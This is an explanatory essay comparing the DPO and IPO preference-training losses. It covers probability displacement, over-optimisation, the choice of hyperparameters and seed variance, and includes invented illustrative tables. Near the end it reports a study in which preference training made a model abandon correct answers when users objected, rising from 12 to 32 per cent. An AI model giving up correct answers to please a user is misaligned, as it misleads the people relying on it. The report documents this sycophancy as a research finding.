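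They found it even with one-word answers, which seems to contradict the GPT-2 result. The difference is probably due to which weights can change. Yuan and colleagues prove that the preferred word gains probability in a simplified model where only the last layer learns, and Razin and colleagues prove a similar result. In an ordinary run, the model's internal representation of the prompt changes too. Training moves that representation away from the rejected word, which can also move it away from the preferred word if the two words have similar representations.

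Each model's task was to respond to a statement with one word indicating agreement or disagreement. In each run, Razin and colleagues trained a model on a single prompt for 100 steps and recorded the largest fall in the preferred word's probability. They averaged the results over up to ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred word, rejected word | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | 0.99 to 0.95 |
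| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | 0.91 to 0.66 |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | 0.62 to 0.59 |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | 0.88 to 0.01 |

When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", both answers lost probability, and much of it went to "Yes". This happened under both the logistic and squared losses. Accuracy on the pair could still be perfect because "Never" lost probability faster than "No" did.

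IPO has the smaller fall in three of the table's four rows, but Razin and colleagues did not design the experiment to rank the losses. They gave IPO a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, against 10⁻⁷ for DPO, because higher rates made IPO unstable. Their optimiser, RMSProp, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, much as Adam does, so the IPO runs probably moved the weights about a tenth as far in the same 100 steps. Some of the smaller falls may therefore be the early part of larger ones.

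Displacement can do serious harm in realistic training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, on pairs of its own answers. In over 70 per cent of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so training often lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. The loss fell, but the model's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the most distinct answers, as measured from the model's internal representations, raised the refusal rate.

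Adding a supervised term that rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less. For Llama, Razin and colleagues chose a weight of 0.1 for this term with DPO and 1,000 with IPO, because smaller weights had no noticeable effect on the much larger IPO loss.

The curve for the preferred answers can fall moderately while the model improves. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers before preference training, so these answers resemble what it would write itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* points out that the average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference model's own answers is minus a KL divergence, so it can never be positive. Almost any change to the model therefore makes the preferred answers less probable on average. In that study's experiments, win rates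 first improved and then declined as this average fell. Reading some of the model's new answers is a better test of harm than the curve alone.

### Equal steps can compare different stages

In the one-pair model, when kt is 1, the IPO margin is 4.3 and the DPO margin is 0.05. A comparison at that step would be between a nearly finished IPO run and a DPO run that has hardly begun. Adam removes most of this gap, but a difference in learning rates can bring it back. Later the problem reverses, because IPO has settled near its target while DPO is still widening its margins. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) gives this continued widening as one reason why DPO often becomes unstable over several passes through the data and needs early stopping.

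An invented example shows how much the choice of step can matter. The win rates are against the same fixed opponent.

| Steps | DPO drift (KL) | DPO win rate | IPO drift (KL) | IPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 54% | 6 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 61% | 10 | 63% |
| 2,000 | 15 | 58% | 11 | 63% |

IPO's win rate is 7 points higher than DPO's after 500 steps and 5 points higher after 2,000. But at a drift of 6, both models win 61 per cent of comparisons. IPO's best result comes at a drift of 10 or 11, where there is no DPO checkpoint, so we cannot tell from the table whether DPO would have matched it. A fair comparison needs enough checkpoints, and enough values of beta and tau, to plot win rate against drift over the same range for both losses.

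This kind of plot comes from research on RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on its labels, optimised answers against the second model, and tracked the gold score. Too much optimisation against the imperfect second model can lower the gold score. The relation between drift and gold score took a different form for reinforcement learning than for choosing the best of several sampled answers, so drift alone does not determine quality.

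Tang and colleagues compared DPO, IPO and other losses on a summarisation task, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the gold judge. They trained each loss at several values of beta for 20,000 steps and evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the curves looked similar across losses, with similar peaks at similar KL divergences. But the squared loss peaked at a beta of about 1 and most others at about 10. Comparing the losses at a single beta would therefore have suggested a difference in quality that mostly disappears when the whole curves are compared.

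### The 2024 study of over-optimisation

A few months later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested the same question. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of beta. Each run made one pass through about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with four intermediate checkpoints. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, shown in random order.

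Win rates rose and then fell with drift under all three losses. With weak regularisation, most runs peaked after about a quarter of the data, then declined while drift kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest under the same settings and declined almost at once. The loss predicted the win rate as poorly as preference accuracy did, so a developer could not have used either curve to decide when to stop training.

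IPO drifted less than DPO and SLiC at the same beta, and its 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline. The lower drift follows partly from the formulas, because the squared loss stops widening the margin at its target and the logistic loss does not. An IPO run can avoid the decline just by not drifting far enough for it to begin. That is useful for a developer who doesn't want to search for the right stopping point, but it does not mean IPO produces better summaries at a given drift.

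The researchers also fitted the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

Here R is the win rate, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). The fitted curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well as the fitted curve. The data therefore support a rise and fall on a square-root scale more than this exact formula. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, which is too large to distinguish small differences between the losses near their peaks.

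The study attributes the decline to the same weakness as in the earlier example with answers A, B and C. Both losses depend only on the gap between A and B, so probability can move to C, which never appears in the data. In a small artificial task with one preference pair, training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Later work looks at how the probabilities move during training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the preferred and rejected answers both lose much of their probability, on test pairs as well as training pairs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, split the DPO gradient into a part that raises the preferred answers and a part that lowers the rejected ones. They measured how much each part moved a Pythia 2.8B model towards the answers it gave at the end of training. Raising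 the preferred answers had the larger effect at first, but lowering the rejected ones gradually came to matter more. The start of a curve may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of it, although early checkpoints can still help to predict the final ranking of runs when tuning hyperparameters.

These later experiments do not repeat the three-way comparison of win rates against drift. The largest model in the 2024 study is small by current standards, and its researchers lacked the computing power for larger ones. They repeated the DPO and SLiC runs, but not the IPO runs, on Gemma 2 2B with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and found the same rise and fall. The finding that the 6.9-billion-parameter IPO model barely declined therefore comes from one dataset and one family of models.

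### What can equal drift hide?

Drift is estimated from sampled answers, so it has sampling error. If log(π/π_ref) has a standard deviation of 8 across 256 sampled answers, the KL estimate has a standard error of 0.5. An estimate of 5 then has a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 6. Two models with the same estimated drift may therefore differ noticeably in their true drift, which matters most where the win rate changes quickly with drift. More samples reduce the standard error, but only with the square root of their number.

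Total KL also grows with answer length. At 0.05 per token, it reaches 5 over 100 tokens and 10 over 200. If IPO and DPO produce answers of different lengths, matching the models on total KL will select different checkpoints than matching them on KL per token. Researchers should state which measure they used.

Different changes can also produce the same KL. Suppose the reference model opens 5 per cent of its answers with a compliment, and model A always does so but is otherwise unchanged. Model B always gives the correct solution to a problem that the reference model solves 5 per cent of the time. Both have a KL divergence of log 20, or about 3.0, but only B has become more useful. Something similar may happen with length. The 2024 study found that length accounted for more of the variation in log(π/π_ref) in the 1-billion-parameter model than in larger ones, and more in runs with little drift.

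Matching the average margin on the held-out pairs does not replace measuring drift, because the KL divergence depends on answers the trained model writes, while the margin depends on supplied answers. Tang and colleagues compared KL with the average of h²/2 on the dataset's pairs. The two rose together while the model stayed close to the reference model, with KL about ten times as large, but the relation weakened when beta was small and the margins grew quickly.

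Comparing models only at equal drift leaves out how easily each loss keeps drift under control. If IPO stays near its best drift for thousands of steps and DPO stays near its own for only a few hundred, their best checkpoints may be equally good, but DPO's is easier to miss. A plot of drift against steps, next to the plot of win rate against drift, shows this difference.

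## How should the hyperparameters be chosen for each loss?

Hyperparameters are settings that developers fix before training, such as the learning rate and the constants beta and tau. The same number has a different effect in each loss, so giving DPO and IPO equal values can put one of them at a disadvantage. Many comparisons use equal values so that any difference in the results should come from the loss.

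### Why is "same beta, same learning rate" not neutral?

Beta and tau both keep the trained model close to the reference model, but at the same value they do so with different strength. The table shows the best margins calculated from the earlier formulas, log(p/(1−p))/beta for DPO and (2p−1)/(2 tau) for IPO, where p is the share of people who prefer the first answer.

| p | Best h under DPO, beta = 0.1 | Best h under IPO, tau = 0.1 | Tau that would match DPO |
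|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 0.025 |
| 0.75 | 11.0 | 2.5 | 0.023 |
| 0.90 | 22.0 | 4.0 | 0.018 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 4.9 | 0.011 |

When DPO's beta and IPO's tau are both 0.1, the best margin under IPO is between a quarter and a ninth of the best margin under DPO, so IPO holds the model much closer to the reference model. To match DPO, tau must be roughly a tenth to a quarter of beta, and no single ratio is right for every pair. Tang and colleagues also found that the logistic loss needs a higher beta than the squared loss for similar regularisation.

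Averaging log-probabilities over tokens also changes what the constants mean. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained DPO with a beta of 0.1 and IPO with a constant of 0.8. The IPO runs probably had weaker regularisation despite the larger constant, because they used length normalisation. Their target was 1/(2 × 0.8) = 0.625 per token, which equals a summed margin of 125 if both answers have 200 tokens. The DPO loss would imply a preference probability of 90 per cent at a margin of 22.

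Two versions of the logistic loss can also need very different betas when their log-probabilities are on different scales. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) proposed N-DPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens and adds a penalty for changes in the two answers' total probability. The beta values selected in the paper's search were 1 or 3 for N-DPO, depending on the model, and 0.01 or 0.03 for DPO, which sums log-probabilities. For 200-token answers, a beta of 3 applied to averages is equivalent to 3/200 = 0.015 applied to sums, so the two methods ended up with similar regularisation.

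A shared learning rate does less harm under Adam, which cancels most of the difference in gradient scale, but it may still suit one loss better than the other. Viano and colleagues trained most methods at 10⁻⁶ but lowered the rate to 10⁻⁷ to get good results from IPO and from Distilled DPO, which also uses a squared loss. Razin and colleagues also needed a lower rate for IPO than for DPO. Neither team ran a controlled test of the best rate for each loss, but their choices are a reason to try lower rates for IPO.

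### When do two objectives differ only in their constants?

Some objectives with different names are the same formula with the constants rearranged. Tuning both would then repeat one search. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, describes a procedure called Opal for finding such cases. It writes each objective as a curve applied to a margin between two answers, then checks three conditions:

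- The margin must be a difference between two scores, one for each answer.
- Any weight on the margin may depend on the prompt but not on the particular pair.
- The curve must be strictly monotone, meaning that it always rises or always falls.

Adding the margins around a cycle of three answers tests the first condition. Suppose answers a, b and c have log-ratios log(π/π_ref) of 3, 1 and −2. The margin of a over b is 2, that of b over c is 3, and that of c over a is −5. These add up to zero, as they must whenever each margin is the difference between two answers' individual scores. A non-zero sum for any three answers would show that no such scores exist.

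If an objective meets all three conditions, Opal reduces it to a standard form made up of a score adjustment, a weight and a curve. Gaikwad applied the procedure to 33 methods and reports that DPO has the same standard form as nine other methods, while IPO has a different one. Eight methods have no standard form, including KTO, whose weights differ between pairs with the same prompt.

DPO and IPO are different objectives, but some of Gaikwad's other classifications are doubtful. The squared loss falls and then rises, so IPO should fail the third condition, yet Gaikwad lists it as reducible. Gaikwad also treats conservative DPO as equivalent to ordinary DPO. With ε at 0.1, the conservative loss is lowest at h = 2.2/beta, whereas the ordinary loss has no lowest point. Gaikwad defines equivalence as agreement on preference orderings and on the best decisions, but two losses can agree on both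 and still train different models.

Tuning calls for a stricter test. Two losses that use the same h are interchangeable if, for every value of one loss's constant, there is a value of the other's that gives

$$L_1(h) = A\,L_2(h) + B \quad \text{for every } h, \text{ with } A > 0$$

Here A and B may depend on the constants but not on h. The original squared loss and Tang and colleagues' version of it pass this test when beta equals 2 tau, so a developer can search the hyperparameters for one and convert the result for the other, as long as gradient clipping has the same effect on both. The logistic and squared losses fail the test because only the squared loss has a lowest point, so each needs its own search.

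### How sensitive is DPO to its settings?

Mahadik and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 259,000 preference pairs from the Dolci-Instruct-DPO dataset. They tested each size with all nine combinations of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three betas (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), plus extra settings for a total of 10 to 18 per size.

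Mahadik and colleagues scored the models on eleven benchmarks. A language model judged the answers in four chat benchmarks. The other seven were static benchmarks with fixed scoring rules, covering science, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following. To combine the scores, they expressed each one as the number of standard deviations above or below that benchmark's mean, then averaged the results.

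For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart in Elo, a rating system from chess. A gap of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so the best model would beat the worst in 84.5 per cent of comparisons. At its best, DPO gained only 176 points over the starting model, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before training. Someone who tested DPO with one of those settings could therefore conclude that it doesn't work at all.

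To measure the cost of a poor choice, Mahadik and colleagues used normalised regret:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{chosen score}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}$$

A regret of 0 means the selection method chose the best setting, and 1 means it chose the worst. If the scores range from −1 to 1 and the chosen setting scores 0.5, the regret is 0.25.

Choosing the setting with the lowest loss on 1,300 held-out pairs gave an average regret of 0.50 on the static benchmarks, 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.53 across all eleven. For the smallest model, this method gave the worst setting for chat. The rank correlation between low loss and good scores was 0.10 for static benchmarks, 0.18 for chat and 0.14 overall, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

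At a fixed beta, the correlation ranged from −0.67 for the smallest model to 0.67 for the largest. Preference accuracy on the training pairs ranked learning rates almost perfectly for the two smallest models, but its correlations for the three larger ones were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11. These figures are rough because each beta was tested with only a few learning rates.

Held-out loss was a better guide in an earlier set of searches by the same team. Each search tried 20 settings over wider ranges, starting from models with slightly different supervised training. The setting with the lowest held-out loss had an average regret of 0.16 on static benchmarks and 0.39 on chat. It was the best setting for static benchmarks at two of the five sizes. Held-out loss may be a fair guide for some purposes, but the results vary too much for a developer to rely on it alone.

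### Do good settings carry over to other models and datasets?

The next table gives the best settings for each size, with learning rates in units of 10⁻⁶. The fourth column shows the regret on all benchmarks when Mahadik and colleagues trained on another dataset, UltraFeedback, using whichever of the nine shared settings was best on Dolci. The last column shows the rank correlation between scores after about 30 per cent of training on Dolci and final scores.

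| Model size | Best for chat (rate, beta) | Best for static (rate, beta) | Regret on UltraFeedback | Early and final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 4, 0.02 | 8, 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.4, 0.01 | 2, 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 8B | 0.4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 14B | 0.4, 0.01 | 4, 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

For chat, the best learning rate was 20 times as high for the smallest model as for the three largest. The nine shared settings ranked similarly at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and also among the three larger sizes, but every chat correlation between the two groups' rankings was negative. The best overall setting at 1.7 billion parameters gave almost the highest regret possible when used at 4 billion, although the best one at 0.6 billion gave a regret of only 0.29 at 8 billion. Tuning on a small model is therefore an unreliable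 way to choose settings for a larger one, even within one model family.

The hyperparameters may fail to transfer between datasets partly because the runs differ in length. The UltraFeedback runs took about 469 steps, against 2,031 on Dolci, and shorter runs may need a higher learning rate to move the model as far. The best UltraFeedback setting did use the highest rate in the shared grid at every size. The advice for developers is the same whether the cause is the data or the run length, because a new dataset usually means a new run length too.

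The best setting also depends on the benchmark. At 8 billion parameters, the best learning rate for static benchmarks was ten times the best rate for chat benchmarks. The chat benchmarks mostly gave similar rankings of the settings, with mean correlations of 0.47 to 0.84, while the static benchmarks often gave different ones. Two judges ranked the settings almost identically at every model size except the smallest, where their rankings were negatively correlated. Such agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right, since they may share a bias.

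Partial runs were a better guide to hyperparameters than settings borrowed from another model. At 4 billion parameters, choosing the best setting after 600 steps gave zero regret, meaning that no other setting tested had a better final score. But early rankings can fluctuate. In the 1.7-billion-parameter runs on UltraFeedback, the correlation between the early and final chat rankings fell to 0.08 after 96 steps and returned to 0.72 after 144.

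These checkpoints came from full-length runs, and the learning rate was still near its peak at that point. A developer copying the method should therefore plan a full run and pause it at 600 steps rather than plan a 600-step run. It is also safer to use early scores only to rank settings within one loss, because DPO and IPO can be at different stages of training after the same number of steps.

Mahadik and colleagues tested only DPO, so they provide no direct evidence on how sensitive IPO is. They also trained each setting with a single seed. Some of the 295-point gap must therefore be luck, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high and the worst too low. The best overall beta on Dolci was 0.01 at every size, which was the lowest value in the main search, so a lower one might have done better.

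### Can tuning outweigh the choice of method?

Viano and colleagues give a clear example with two new methods. Their data include a rating for each answer as well as the preference label. RDPO, the first method, subtracts a multiple of the gap between the two ratings from the scaled margin:

$$L_{\text{RDPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta h - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1} \times \text{rating gap}\right)$$

A smaller β₁ gives the ratings more influence. ML-RDPO, the second method, adds a squared term for the ratings, divided by a constant V, to the ordinary DPO loss. The experiments covered five values each of β₁ and V on Zephyr 7B and measured win rates on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark.

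| RDPO, β₁ | Win rate | ML-RDPO, V | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 1 | 2.4% |
| 1/10 | 23.4% | 1/10 | 17.7% |
| 1/40 | 17.8% | 1/50 | 19.1% |
| 1/100 | 16.0% | 1/100 | 23.5% |
| 1/125 | 15.2% | 1/200 | 19.6% |

Changing one constant doubled RDPO's win rate. With standard errors of 1.1 to 1.5 points, sampling of prompts can't explain a difference of 11.7 points. At their best values, the two methods were practically equal, but with both constants at 1 RDPO would have appeared far better. The starting model scored 15.1 per cent, so the wrong constant made either method worse than no preference training. (The table's caption names the starting model as the opponent, but a model should score about 50 per cent against itself. The opponent was more likely GPT-4, as in the paper's main experiments.)

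The sweep also complicates the main comparison, because RDPO had five trials on Zephyr while DPO apparently ran only at its usual settings. Viano and colleagues reported results on the same benchmark they had used to choose β₁, so RDPO's Zephyr score is probably somewhat too high. They reused that β₁ for Llama and Mistral models without retuning, which makes those results better evidence.

Some constants matter less. Im and colleagues varied the strength of N-DPO's penalty from 0.025 to 0.1, and preference accuracy changed by at most 1.3 percentage points on any of three models. But they searched beta and the learning rate again at each strength, which could have compensated for the change. Accuracy is also a weaker measure of answer quality than win rate. It is hard to know in advance which constants can safely stay fixed, so a short trial with widely spaced values is worth running.

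### A search with 12 trials per loss

The following search gives DPO and IPO 12 training runs each. Nine runs form a grid of three learning rates and three values of beta or tau. The other three extend the grid if the best result lies at its edge.

Both losses get the same tuning budget, but their hyperparameter values can differ. For DPO, the grid covers betas of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The matching values of tau for IPO lie between a tenth and a quarter of these, so one-fifth is a reasonable start. This gives taus of 0.002, 0.006 and 0.02, with target margins of 250, 83 and 25. Neighboring values differ by a factor of about three, which is wide enough that the exact conversion hardly matters. DPO's learning rates run from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁶, and IPO's start a step lower because other researchers have needed lower rates.

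Every model answers the same 500 validation prompts, and a judge compares its answers with those of the starting model in both orders. This win rate is the yardstick for both losses, and preference accuracy serves only to discard failed runs. The win rates below are invented. DPO comes first:

| beta | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 57% | 59% |
| 0.03 | 56% | 61% | 60% |
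| 0.01 | 58% | 63% | 55% |
| 0.003 (added) | 59% | 62% | 49% |

In the first nine runs, the best result is 63 per cent at a beta of 0.01, the lowest value in the grid. The three spare runs therefore use a beta of 0.003. None of them does better, so the best beta is probably near 0.01.

The table also shows why the learning rate and beta need to be tuned together. Suppose a developer tuned the learning rate first, with beta at 0.1, and chose 3 × 10⁻⁶. Tuning beta at that rate, they would then choose 0.03 and get a win rate of 60 per cent. They would never try the better combination, because the best learning rate changes with beta.

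| tau | Rate 10⁻⁷ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁶ (added) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 52% | 55% | 59% | 61% |
| 0.006 | 53% | 58% | 64% | 62% |
| 0.002 | 54% | 59% | 62% | 57% |

For IPO, the best of the first nine results is at the highest learning rate, so the spare runs extend the grid in that direction. The best setting is again unchanged. If one of the added runs had given the best result, that result would also have been at the edge of the grid, and each loss should then have received another three runs. If the best of the first nine results had been in the middle of the grid, the spare runs could have tested values close to it.

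The highest win rates in the search are 64 per cent for IPO and 63 per cent for DPO, but selecting the highest score biases both upwards. If all 12 models were equally good and their errors independent, the highest of their scores on 500 prompts would exceed the true win rate by 3.6 points on average. The models all answer the same prompts, so their errors are partly shared and the bias is smaller than that, though still present.

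The final test therefore uses 1,000 prompts that played no part in the search. Suppose DPO now wins 60.2 per cent and IPO 60.9 per cent. Both scores have fallen, as expected, and the gap of 0.7 points is too small to rank the losses. The developer must not choose another setting after seeing these results, because the test prompts would then become part of the search.

Im and colleagues chose their settings on AlpacaEval 1 and reported results on AlpacaEval 2, which uses the same prompts with a stronger opponent. The second benchmark is therefore not an independent test, since any setting that happened to suit those prompts would keep some of its advantage.

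A final test should look for harm that the chosen measure does not detect. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For OLMo 3 7B, DPO raised this rate from 12 to 32 per cent, although the training data contained no obvious examples of the behaviour. IPO and five other objectives raised it at least as much. Judges that see only single answers would probably not have detected the increase.

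Partial runs can reduce the compute needed for the search. Training all 12 settings for 30 per cent of a full run and finishing only the best four would take the compute of 12 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.7 = 6.4 full runs per loss, plus the extra evaluations. Programs that use earlier results to propose the next setting can also help, but not much at this scale. In simulations based on Mahadik and colleagues' DPO runs, such programs did no better than random choice with about two full runs. With about 16, the most reliable one improved the average chat score by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations.

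### Are equal budgets fair?

Giving each loss the same number of runs can favour losses with fewer constants. A grid of twelve runs can cover three or four values of each constant if the loss has two constants, but only two or three values if it has three. A loss with an extra constant might be better at its best settings and still score worse because the search never tried them.

Giving such a loss more runs creates the opposite problem. Im and colleagues searched nine settings for DPO and up to 45 for N-DPO, which has the additional penalty strength. If all the settings were equally good, the best of 45 independent scores would exceed the best of nine by about 0.7 standard errors, or 1.6 points with 500 prompts. Even so, DPO scored slightly higher than N-DPO on two of the three models on the benchmark used for selection. A bigger concern is that DPO's chosen beta was the lowest value in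 the grid for all three models, so N-DPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 could be partly due to not trying lower values for DPO. N-DPO's chosen learning rates were also at the upper edge of the grid, so it may have had room to improve as well.

The right tuning budget depends on the purpose of the comparison. Equal budgets suit developers who are choosing a method, because they have to tune it themselves and an extra constant takes more runs to tune. Researchers who want to know which loss can produce the better model should keep adding runs for each loss until its best score stops improving. A plot of the best score against the number of runs serves both groups. Equal budgets put neither DPO nor IPO at much of a disadvantage, since each has one scale constant and a learning rate. IPO would have an extra setting only if the choice between summed and averaged log-probabilities counted as one.

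Published defaults are also worth testing, because many users never tune anything and need to know which loss works better as supplied. Li's comparison of 20 DPO variants without separate tuning is closer to that question. Adding the default to the search takes only one more run per loss and shows how much tuning helped. But a loss that does badly at its default may just have a poor default, and TRL's shared default of 0.1 regularises IPO much more strongly than DPO.

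## Why is one training run per loss not enough?

In the search example, IPO won 60.9 per cent of comparisons and DPO won 60.2 per cent, each in a single training run. If the developer changed only the seed and repeated both runs, both scores would move and their order might reverse.

The random seed sets the order of the training data and the starting values of any added weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, is a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, some of which start at random values. Each update depends on the weights from the previous one, so small early differences between runs can grow.

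### Seed variance and sampling error

A test score contains two kinds of chance. Sampling error comes from the choice of test prompts, and seed variance comes from training. If the two are independent, their variances add:

$$\text{variance of a score} = \sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \frac{a(1-a)}{n}$$

Here a is the win rate, n is the number of prompts and σ is the standard deviation of the score across seeds. With a win rate of 60 per cent, 1,000 prompts and a seed standard deviation of 2 points, the sampling part is 1.5 points and the total is 2.5. Ten times as many prompts would cut the sampling part to 0.5 points, but the total would only fall to 2.1. A paired test on held-out pairs doesn't remove seed variance either.

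Suppose the test set is so large that sampling error is negligible, and the standard deviation across seeds is still 2 points for each loss. The gap between one DPO run and one IPO run then has a standard deviation of 2 × √2 ≈ 2.8 points. The next table shows how this variation affects a developer who averages the runs of each loss and picks the loss with the higher average.

| Runs per loss | Gap above 2 points although the losses are equal | Better loss comes first, true advantage 1 point | Better loss comes first, true advantage 2 points |
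|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 64% | 76% |
| 3 | 22% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 11% | 79% | 94% |
| 16 | 0.5% | 92% | 99.8% |

With one run each, the scores of two equally good losses differ by more than 2 points almost half the time. If one loss is better by 1 point on average, it scores higher in a single pair of runs 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The number of runs that a comparison needs depends on the ratio of the seed standard deviation σ to the true difference Δ:

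$$\text{runs per loss} \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80 per cent. With σ and Δ both at 2 points, the formula gives about 16 runs per loss. Detecting a 1-point difference would take 63, because halving Δ quadruples the number of runs.

### Should both losses use the same seeds?

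Giving DPO and IPO the same seeds costs nothing and may help. Both losses then see the data in the same order and start from the same added weights. If an order that suits one loss also tends to suit the other, that part of the luck cancels when the developer subtracts the scores. With a correlation of ρ between the two losses' scores on the same seed, the gap has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

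If ρ is 0.5, the earlier example needs 8 runs per loss instead of 16. If ρ is zero, sharing seeds makes little difference. This correlation is hard to guess for DPO and IPO because their first steps are almost identical under Adam without clipping, but the runs separate after that.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares GAPO, a preference-training method it introduces, with SimPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using the same three seeds for both. GAPO won on all three, by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points. The average gap is 3.1 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.4 to 4.7. The paper lists the result for seed 42 separately because its researchers had used that seed while developing the method. This is sensible, since their design choices may have adapted to the luck of that seed.

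*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compares a model before and after DPO. Across five seeds, DPO raised one quality score by an average of 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010. A single run would have been enough to show the direction of an effect that large. But differences between two preference losses are usually much smaller than those between training and no training.

### Reporting the best seed

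Some papers report the highest score from several seeds. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three exceeds the mean by 0.85 standard deviations on average, the best of five by 1.16 and the best of ten by 1.54. With a seed standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs with a new loss would beat a single run of an equally good baseline by an average of 2.3 points.

Running each loss five times and comparing the best scores is fairer, but it favours the loss whose results vary more. If two losses have the same average score but standard deviations across seeds of 3 points and 1 point, the best of five runs will be about 3.5 points above average for the first and 1.2 for the second. A developer who plans to train five models and keep the best might reasonably want that comparison, but it does not show which loss trains the better model in a typical run.

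In the classic demonstration, *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, 2,100 times on four classification tasks, changing only the random seeds. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, their best run scored 77.3, while earlier publications had reported about 70 for the same model. On another task, the best BERT run beat the published scores of XLNet and RoBERTa, two newer models. The expected best score was still rising after hundreds of runs.

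Dodge and colleagues used one seed for the data order and another for the starting values of the final layer, and tried every combination. The two seeds contributed about equally to the spread in results, although the final layer held only 0.0006 per cent of the model's weights. Some starting values did well on several tasks, which all used a final layer of the same shape. A later study with 13 tasks, which included the popular seed 42, found no seed that was best overall. Developers should therefore choose the seeds in advance and report every result.

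### How large is seed variance in practice?

In that later study, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large five times on each of 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.07 points on a task of detecting duplicate questions to 18.2 on the SuperGLUE version of RTE. They call these figures variances, but their formula takes a square root. A standard deviation as large as 18.2 probably means some runs failed completely. For example, three runs at 85 per cent and two at 47 would give an average of 69.8 and a standard deviation of 18.6, close to the reported 69.6 and 18.2.

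They also measured how often models trained with two different seeds gave the same answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, but the two models disagreed on about 5 per cent of the questions. A new seed can therefore change which questions a model gets right with little change in its accuracy.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They had interpreted several differences between training recipes before they repeated one recipe with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This spread was wider than almost every difference they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions.

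The standard deviation of those scores is 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report a sampling error of plus or minus 3.4 points for their test and describe training variance as roughly twice as large. If 3.4 is a 95 per cent margin, as is usual, the sampling standard error is about 1.7 points and the seed standard deviation is 2.5 times that. They calculate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90 per cent power would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

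Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The 95 per cent interval for that 4.4 extends from 2.3 to 27.7. The upper limit is about 6.3 times the estimate with three runs, and would be about 2.9 times with five runs and 1.8 times with ten.

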